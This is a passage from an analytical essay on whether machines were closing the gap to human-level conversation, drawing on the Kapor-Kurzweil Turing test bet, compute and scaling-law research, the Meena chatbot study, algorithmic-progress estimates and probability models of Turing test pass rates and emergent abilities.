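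The bet demands a good deal more than a few minutes. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of typed conversation for a single trial. The judges must not know the human participants, even by reputation, and all four candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

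- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking condition is hard even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would be as likely as anyone else to rank in the top two of four. Since ties count in its favour, it would meet the condition only somewhat more than half the time. A session has at least three trials, and Kapor and Kurzweil did not say how many the computer must pass.

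Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, although he stood to gain. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that he was unhappy about the Goostman announcement. He objected, among other things, that presenting Goostman as a young boy using a second language gave it an excuse. *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes his prediction, made years earlier, that there would be a period of premature claims, which would be "debunked by knowledgeable observers, probably including myself".

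In late 2026 the bet was still open, and there seems to have been no official session. Kurzweil can call for one before the final session in 2029 if he raises the money. Barnett (2020) put the question to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, forecasters there gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass this particular test in time.

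### More compute for the same progress

OpenAI's 2018 analysis started a more careful version of the dispute. Its main finding was that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

The starting point was AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, which its makers trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. The chips could each do 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that a third of this capacity went into useful work:

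$$2 \times 1.58\times10^{12} \times 475{,}000 \text{ seconds} \times 0.33 \approx 5\times10^{17} \text{ operations}.$$

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself in 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. Its co-founder Greg Brockman used the trend in computing power to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, might be near.

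Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for the growth in the largest training runs. The computing they used was growing tenfold every year, but computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of these runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which cost about $10 million, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion, the whole research budget of an Amazon or a Google, could keep up for about four years. The American government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1% of national income. Allowing for much better chips, Carey estimated that the trend could last ten years at most.

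But Carey also worked out which milestones the trend would pass along the way. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, by which age a person has learned to talk and much else. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, the median of the available estimates, the simulation takes about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. With the Moravec estimate that Carey used, 3 × 10¹³ a second, it takes less than 2 × 10²². Anyone who still believed that raw compute brings general intelligence had to explain why AlphaGo Zero, which had already used about nine times that amount, could only play Go.

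Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, went further and argued that OpenAI's figures were, if anything, bad news for people who expected AGI soon. AI's abilities in 2018 were already known. If reaching them had taken far more compute than people had assumed, then each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought.

Suppose, for example, a field has gained ten points on some scale of ability and needs twenty more. If people believe the ten points took a hundredfold increase in compute, they will expect five points from each further tenfold increase and plan on four of them. Then they learn that the increase was really 100,000-fold. Each tenfold increase is now worth only two points, so they need ten of them. If the money runs out after five, which would have been enough under the old estimate, the field will gain only ten of the twenty points it needs.

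Garfinkel regarded this as the normal way to read such data. When drug companies spend more and more on research but find new medicines at the same rate, nobody takes the spending as a sign that many more medicines are coming. The one exception he allowed was that faster growth in compute does bring forward the date of human-level ability if there is good independent evidence that some definite amount of compute is nearly enough for it. He thought it very difficult to make that case convincingly, and the history of estimates of the brain's computing power supports his view.

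A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, located the disagreement precisely. It treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{capability} = \text{compute} \times \text{algorithms}.$$

When the estimate of compute goes up, the estimate of either capability or the algorithms has to change. Garfinkel keeps capability where it was and lowers the estimate of the algorithms. That is right if people can accurately judge how capable the machines are, but if they cannot, the machines may be further along than they look. According to the reply, the algorithms should still take most of the correction, but some of it could go to capability, because researchers judged capability mainly by how impressive the latest results seemed to them.

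Carey and Garfinkel were right about the future of the trend. A doubling every 3.4 months is more than elevenfold growth a year, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI finds fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. At tenfold growth a year, the largest training run of late 2026 would have taken about 10³² operations. Fivefold growth a year from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, gives a figure nearer 10²⁸.

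Garfinkel also said that progress should slow along with the trend, but it did not. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with only about twice the compute used for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Some models that now pass for human in conversation took less compute to train than Carey's median figure for a childhood. So in 2017, when no program conversed well, there was already nearly enough compute for a language model like GPT-3, but researchers still had to learn how to use it.

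### What the contest record leaves open

The sceptics were therefore right that computing power alone is not enough. It grew by seven orders of magnitude without producing a good conversation program, and AlphaGo Zero used an enormous amount of compute but cannot hold a conversation.

Whether the distance stayed the same in all that time is another question, and the contests are poor evidence on it, because the programs in them hardly used the extra power. In 1977 a hobbyists' magazine printed a version of ELIZA that people could type into a home computer. The later contest winners had many more patterns, tens of thousands in some cases, but a computer can search tens of thousands of patterns in a moment. On a machine a thousand times faster, such a program gives the same answer slightly sooner. That was not even an advantage, since the 1991 winner did well partly by imitating a person's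 typing mistakes. It is as if someone judged a fertiliser by a field that never received any. (Moravec made a similar excuse for AI research as a whole, with its thirty years at one MIPS, although OpenAI's data show steady growth in the compute used for learning programs over that time.)

A sceptic can answer that programmers were free to use more computing power but had no idea how, and that this missing idea was the gap. That is a good answer, but nobody can tell from the outside how long a missing idea will take to find. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, appeared in 2017 in a paper that OpenAI lists among recent results that needed only modest compute. Training it took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about twenty thousand times fewer than AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 then used about forty thousand times as much compute on the same basic design. In 2018, between the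 two, the Loebner Prize again went to a program built on hand-written patterns, so a judge at that contest would have seen no sign of the coming advance.

Even if people had tried every level of compute with the best methods they could think of, their failures would have raised both the chance that compute will never be enough and the chance that the next increase will be. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that compute will never be enough and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude, 5% for each. Seven orders of magnitude without success remove 35 points and leave 65. The chance that compute will never be enough is now 50/65, or 77%, and the chance that the next factor of ten will be enough has risen from 5% to 5/65, or 7.7%. The size of these changes depends on the person's starting beliefs, which is one reason the two camps could look at the same record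 for forty years without either persuading the other.

The later success also owed a good deal to hardware, not only to ideas. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Pinker's remark that processing power is not pixie dust is still true of that decade, but it would have been a bad guide to how companies should spend their money.

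### The same argument about the ARC puzzles

Sceptics made almost the same argument again after language models had learned to converse. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the training compute of leading models rose about 600-fold in those four years. Sceptics could reasonably conclude that larger models were not getting any closer to this kind of reasoning.

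At the end of 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. Chollet and colleagues then released a harder set, and they reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored only 3% on it. By November 2026, ARC Prize had recorded 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

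Scores rose even faster on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve its interactive environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The first jump, in 2024, supports the sceptics on one point, since 600 times more training compute had hardly changed the score, and a new way of training and using the models raised it. But anyone who took the 5% score of early 2024 as a measure of the remaining distance was badly wrong by the end of that year, and anyone who did the same with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was also wrong by November.

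## The case that the gap was closing before it showed in conversation

In 2018 a program built from hand-written patterns could still win the Loebner Prize. By then researchers had spent years training larger and larger neural networks to predict text, and the networks' prediction errors were falling steadily. People who think the gap was closing all along consider those errors a better measure of progress than the contest. They argue that a program that predicts text a little better each year is getting closer to human conversation, even if nobody would yet mistake it for a person.

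*The Scaling Hypothesis* roughly describes what a network learns as its error falls. Its figures are in bits per character, the same kind of measure as the loss, but averaged over characters instead of tokens.

| Error, in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing yet |
| about 5 | how common each letter is, and the space |
| 3 to 4 | which words exist, and how punctuation works |
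| about 2 | enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | as much as people use to predict text |

On these figures, a network at 3 bits has come more than two-thirds of the way from 8 bits to 0.7, but it still writes nonsense, so anyone who tried to chat with it would conclude that it had made no progress.

### The scaling laws of 2020

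Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how quickly the error falls. They trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages. The shape of the network, such as whether it had many thin layers or a few thick ones, made little difference. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. If the developer divides the compute C well between a larger model and longer training, then

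$$L \propto C^{-0.050}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Seven orders of magnitude multiply it by 10⁻⁰·³⁵, or about 0.45, so they cut it by a little over half. (Seven orders of magnitude is also roughly how much computing power grew between ELIZA and Eugene Goostman.)

A fall in loss that looks modest can mean a large fall in perplexity. Suppose the loss starts at an invented value of 4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. After a ten-million-fold increase in compute, the loss is about 1.8 and the perplexity is about 6. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the curve has no sudden change.

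Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was ending, though they knew it had to level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas contradicted each other beyond about 9 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times what GPT-3 used, because the loss they expected from that much compute was lower than the loss they thought possible with so little text. They called this estimate highly uncertain.

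Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

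They checked this by training a model called Chinchilla with as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was also trained on only 300 billion tokens. Developers had been using much of their compute to train models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

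Hoffmann and colleagues also added a floor to the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows, but E, the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, stays the same. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives two fitted values for E, 1.69 and 1.82. The rest of the loss, which is avoidable, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155 or −0.178, depending on the fit. Ten times the compute therefore removes 30 to 34% of the avoidable loss, and ten million times the compute removes 92 to 94%.

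So the same growth in compute can seem to cover just over half the distance or more than nine-tenths of it, depending on whether one measures from zero or from the floor.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and back. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one, and many of the team's models were small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team started every training run with a warm-up period too long for the smallest models, some of which should have finished training before it ended. Correcting these ordinary mistakes leaves the main finding in place. But the exponents differ between sets of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence*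 (2026) recommends treating any such law as a local fit to data rather than a universal theorem.

### The Meena study

A lower loss does not necessarily mean better conversation. Kaplan and colleagues left this open, though they warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". The first direct evidence on the question came in the same month, January 2020, when Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google published *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They had built Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters that learned only to predict the next token in social media conversations. They trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words, going through them 164 times. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or half as many as GPT-3's training took.

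Adiwardana and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to what the other person had said. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific. If someone writes "I've just come back from Norway", the reply "Nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit many other remarks. "Did you see the fjords?" is both sensible and specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

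The second question, whether a reply is specific, is meant to catch the vague replies that had worked so well for contest programs. To show why it was needed, the team wrote a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok". Workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural network from Microsoft. But none of the simple program's replies were specific, so its average across the two questions was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

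The team ran the test in two ways. In the first, each program replied to the same 1,477 openings of one to three turns, some taken from Loebner Prize transcripts. In the second, people chatted freely with a program for 14 to 28 turns, and workers judged the program's replies. The people chatting knew they were talking to a machine, so this was not a Turing test.

To find out whether prediction error mattered, they trained many versions of Meena, with different numbers of layers, lengths of training and so on, and compared each version's perplexity with its score. The two were closely related. In the free conversations, a straight line through the points accounted for 93% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.93), and with the fixed openings for 94%. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, also conversed best. The scores for free conversation were:

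| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | not given separately | not given separately | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | not given separately | not given separately | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize five times, but the team tested the version on its website rather than the one that competed. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft, was at a particular disadvantage because the volunteers shared an account and the public version had been cut down.

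The most telling comparison is between Mitsuku and the two neural networks. DialoGPT, with 762 million parameters, did worse than Mitsuku. The basic version of Meena, with more than three times as many parameters and far more training, did much better. Someone who had compared only DialoGPT and Mitsuku in 2019 could have concluded that learning from text was the inferior method. (Some of DialoGPT's low score may be the fault of the test, since Microsoft had not released its procedure for choosing words and the Google team had to write its own.)

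The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. All the points on the line are versions of one system trained on the same text, and the team did not know whether the line would continue at lower perplexities. Perplexity was also not the only thing that helped, since the step from 72% to 79% came from a better way of choosing among likely words and a rule that removed repetitions, with no change to the trained network.

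By the team's measure, Meena had covered most of the distance between Mitsuku and a person, scoring 79% against 86% for people. But an interrogator in a Turing test would still have easily identified it as a machine. The workers judged one reply at a time, and a single bad reply can give a machine away. In about a third of the conversations with the basic version, Meena began to repeat itself towards the end. In one of them it answered five different remarks, including an accusation of lying, by saying that it would love to go to Japan.

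### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI was following the same approach with less interest in conversation. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but this seems to be a slip, because the essay gives GPT-2's loss (3.3) in bits and GPT-3's (1.73) in nats, the units based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the drop was about a quarter. This is approximate, since one number comes from a graph and the other from a fitted formula.

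A drop of a quarter was enough for GPT-3 to learn new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 could hardly do. Gwern, who wrote the essay, thought nothing in the standard test scores would have led anyone to expect what GPT-3 could write. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls that many people scoffed at the waste of training a model a hundred times larger for moderate gains, and that the consensus was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing.

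GPT-3 was still awkward in conversation because it had learned only to continue text. OpenAI post-trained a later model of the same family on example replies written by people and on people's ratings of the model's own replies, and released it as ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of what looked to the public like a sudden leap was new and came from the post-training, but prediction error had been falling for years before most people first chatted with a language model.

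### How much of the progress was computing power

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula in which each year has the same effect as a larger model and more text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

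Between 2014 and 2023, improvement in algorithms at that rate would have had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Compute itself grew about a millionfold. In orders of magnitude, that is 4.3 for algorithms and 6 for compute, so compute accounts for a little under 60% of the total. Ho and colleagues also used a second method, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By that method, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

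For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, the second method gives 57% to the larger model, 36% to the larger amount of text and only 7% to better algorithms. If that is right, the case for computing power is strongest for exactly the years in which language models began to write well. But the method has weaknesses:

- Ho and colleagues nowhere observed a gain of 22,000 times. They extended a trend to get it.
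- Developers usually brought in new algorithms and larger budgets together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.
- The data cannot show whether models needed less text because the algorithms were better or because the text was.
- Post-training is not included at all.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Including estimates for those they could not test, the total was still below a hundred, far short of 22,000.

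Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves gives a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and about 350 at those of 2023. Adding the smaller improvements and the better balance that Hoffmann and colleagues found between model size and amount of training text brings the total factor for 2023 to 3,360. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is very little compute by present standards, the same improvements may give a factor of only about 20.

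The extrapolation goes far beyond these experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result a lot. Still, if gains depend on scale even roughly in this way, the question of shares has no single answer.

Suppose that a new network design gives an 8-fold gain on a small computing budget and a 350-fold gain on a large one. A laboratory that gets the large budget before adopting the design will credit the design with the 350-fold gain. If it adopts the design first, it will credit the design with only an 8-fold gain and attribute the rest of the improvement to the larger budget. Both attributions are valid, and the resulting model is the same in either case.

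*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticises the usual method of estimating algorithmic progress, which credits algorithms with any improvement that compute does not explain. It considers an extreme alternative model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from test scores instead of loss. It assumes that improvements help equally at every scale, but notes that if they do not, the gains could be much larger for big compute budgets.

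The estimates for data and post-training are rougher still. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better text at up to a factor of three, which they call highly uncertain, while the makers of one dataset claim a factor of ten. The estimate for data may well rise, since Gundlach and colleagues also cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". For post-training, they quote an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change to models that reason at length gave about the same gain as ten times more pretraining compute, but required much more inference compute.

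Computing power was still a major factor. Even by the lowest estimate, it accounts for more than half of the progress in predicting text, and the largest algorithmic gain, the change to transformers, apparently helped so much only because companies had the compute to exploit it. This partly reconciles Moravec with McCarthy, who thought existing computers might be enough with better programs. The transformer was a better program, but on a small computer its advantage would have looked modest.

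### Models the size of Turing's store

Turing guessed that 10⁹ bits of storage would be enough to play the imitation game. At 16 bits per parameter, that holds about 62 million parameters. Meena would need about 40 times as much storage, and GPT-3 2,800 times.

Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a transformer of that size cannot get its loss below about 2.9, however much text it learns from. That is a perplexity of about 19, compared with 10 for a model the size of GPT-2. Better algorithms have probably lowered this limit since, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small models have gained the least from them. All the models in those experiments would have fitted into Turing's store. Ho and colleagues likewise say their work offers no compelling evidence that extremely small models can be trained, now or later, to match much larger ones. Both groups measured how well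 models predict text, though, and did not test their small models in conversation.

### Who said so beforehand

Someone who knows the outcome can easily find a falling curve. If nobody at the time took the curve as a sign that human-level conversation was coming, the claim that the gap was visibly closing is only hindsight.

The idea predates the language models that bore it out. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues, who started from Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people can predict English with an error of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. By 1996, a program that only counted which characters tend to follow which had reached 1.46. Collobert and colleagues asked, without predicting the answer, whether a machine could learn grammar and something about the world by closing the remaining 0.2 bits.

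Their figures are also awkward for anyone who wants to use prediction error as a measure of closeness. In 1996 a program with no grasp of meaning was already within 0.2 bits of people, at a time when Loebner Prize winners relied on whimsy and stock phrases. (They also show how rough the table at the start of this section is, since a program at 1.46 bits should have sounded human for a few sentences.)

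Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of neural networks in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Hardly anything could refute that prediction. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google made a much more definite one in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 and almost three years before ChatGPT. They wrote that a human-level score of 86% was "potentially within reach" if they could lower the perplexity further. They named both the quantity to watch and the score it should lead to, but gave no date.

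Gwern's essay, published at the end of May 2020, lists Moravec, Sutskever and a few others as people who had believed in scaling all along, but Gwern drew up the list after seeing GPT-3. Gwern had been sceptical for years and had expected the curve to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters. On whether anyone had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, Gwern writes, "Not that I know of." Some informed people expected the opposite, including Nostalgebraist in *larger language models may disappoint you*, even while accepting for the sake of argument that the loss would keep falling.

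OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what the company's researchers believed than anything they said. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 million to train GPT-3, when few others would have risked that much on a larger copy of an existing model.

The charge of hindsight is unfair to the people who worked on language models in 2019 and 2020, since some of them said in advance that lower error would bring better conversation, but it does apply to anyone who extends the claim back to ELIZA. The models that Ho and colleagues collected start in 2012, and the compute figures in 2014. Before then, forecasters had no steady curve relating compute to the prediction of text. Even in 2020, nobody knew how low the error had to go before a machine could pass for a person, so the curve showed that the gap was closing but not how much of it was left.

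Those who judged by the conversations and those who judged by the curve still disagree about why a machine can improve for years without seeming any more human, whether machines have now reached parity, and whether anyone can measure the distance to parity before a machine gets there.

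## Why a machine seems human only when it is close to parity

A machine can get much closer to human-level conversation without being picked as the human more often in a Turing test. The interrogator reports which partner seemed more human, but not by how much, so a huge difference and a clear but smaller one lead to the same verdict. Basic probability theory shows how long this could hide a machine's progress.

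### Choosing between two partners

Suppose that each partner gives the interrogator an impression of being human, which we can place on a scale. The impression varies from game to game, because interrogators ask different questions and sometimes misread a joke. Take the typical size of this variation (its standard deviation) as one unit, and let d be the number of units by which the person seems more human than the machine on average. If the variation follows a bell curve and is independent for the two partners, the difference between their impressions averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The interrogator picks the machine whenever the difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

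$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Distance d | How often interrogators pick the machine |
|---|---|
| 8 | about once in 130 million games |
| 4 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0 | 50% |

A machine that halves its distance from a person by going from 8 to 4 would almost certainly get no votes from a dozen judges, before or after the change. Halving the distance from 2 to 1 triples its share of the votes.

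Suppose that d starts at 64 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. After four increases, d is 4 and interrogators pick the machine about once in 430 games. After two more, d is 1 and they pick it in 24% of games. Someone who followed only the votes would see almost no change while compute grew ten-thousand-fold, and then a sudden rise, even though each tenfold increase reduced d by the same proportion.

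This is only a model, since nobody has measured d for a series of machines over the years. It also doesn't prove that past machines were getting closer. A score of zero fits a distance of 80 as well as a distance of 8, so it isn't evidence for or against progress.

The model is less reliable for weak machines, because real interrogators get bored and guess. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) included ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, in five-minute, three-party games. Interrogators picked it over the real person 23% of the time. The formula converts that rate into a distance of only about one unit, which is hard to believe for such a simple program. The rate would also be 23% if 46% of interrogators guessed at random and the rest always spotted ELIZA. One interrogator picked ELIZA with 87% confidence because the real person had been so hostile.

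The distance d also depends on how much evidence the interrogator collects. Four times as much independent evidence halves the noise and so doubles d. By the same rule, extending the test from five minutes to the two hours that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on multiplies d by almost five. A machine that won 36% of the short games would win about 4% of the long ones.

### Twenty replies in a row

A conversation has many replies, and a single bad one can reveal that the speaker is a machine. Suppose each reply passes as human with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure is enough to reveal the machine. A conversation of 20 replies then passes with probability p²⁰. The last column of the table shows the probability of passing if the interrogator overlooks up to two bad replies.

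| Chance that one reply passes | 20 replies, no slip allowed | 20 replies, two slips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 68% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 99.9% |

Raising the share of good replies from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the number of bad ones, but the machine still fails 99 out of 100 conversations under the strict rule. Raising the share from 0.9 to 0.95 also halves the number of bad replies, and the machine then passes three times as often.

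This is again only a model, and the strict rule is certainly too strict. In the Meena study, crowd workers found 97% of real people's replies sensible. If one senseless reply were fatal, people themselves would fail nearly half of all 20-reply conversations. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), an output fails only once its errors exceed a tolerance. That tolerance is zero if the output has to match a target exactly, so the first wrong token is fatal. If two senseless replies were allowed, people would pass 98% of the 20-reply conversations. A machine's pass rate would then rise earlier, though still steeply.

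Replies are not independent either. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models of that year simple tasks of adjustable length, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one or adding long numbers. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent. It stayed almost perfect on shorter tasks, then collapsed at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the combinations.

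One reason may be that errors lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. Meena's tendency to repeat itself towards the end of a conversation looks like a similar fault.

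In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the simple formula is too pessimistic. They cite evidence that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If so, a long output depends on a limited number of critical choices. But they drew on other people's results and did not fit their formula to data, whereas Hou and colleagues measured the decline directly. None of this work tested whether replies seem human, so although it shows that the simple formula is rough, it does not provide a better one for conversation.

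The formula also explains why small gains near the top matter so much. Sinha and colleagues turn it round to find how many steps a model can complete with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A machine has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps if its accuracy on each step, p, is 0.9. That rises to about 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Someone who watched only the accuracy on single steps would think progress had almost stopped after 0.99.

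### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about language models that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict such an ability. The paper listed dozens of examples, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian.

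One of their cases closely resembles the older argument about computers and conversation. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its makers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute and no major change of design, so more compute was enough.

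Arithmetic shows how the scoring can create a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the accuracy of three models on sums of three-digit numbers. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If we treat the answers as three digits long and the errors as independent, the accuracy on a single digit is the cube root of the accuracy on whole sums.

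| Parameters | Whole sums correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

When answers are scored as whole sums, each doubling of model size added about 6 points at first and 19 later, so progress seems to speed up. When they are scored digit by digit, the gain per doubling fell from about 19 points to 13.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most emergent abilities come from scoring of this kind. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they gave the models many more problems, even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, got a few right. (A Turing test with ten judges is likewise too small to measure a pass rate of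 1%.) In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option above all the others. The first works like the 20-reply conversation and the second like the choice between two partners.

Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this, warning that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They found that loss on six of the tasks improved at model sizes where the scores stayed flat. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where a model gives one answer and errors can't accumulate.

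Others later criticized the new measures. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, it has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Counting wrong tokens therefore gives credit to an answer that looks nearly right even when its value is far off. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities still appear suddenly once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even when they are scored by the probability the model gives the correct answer.

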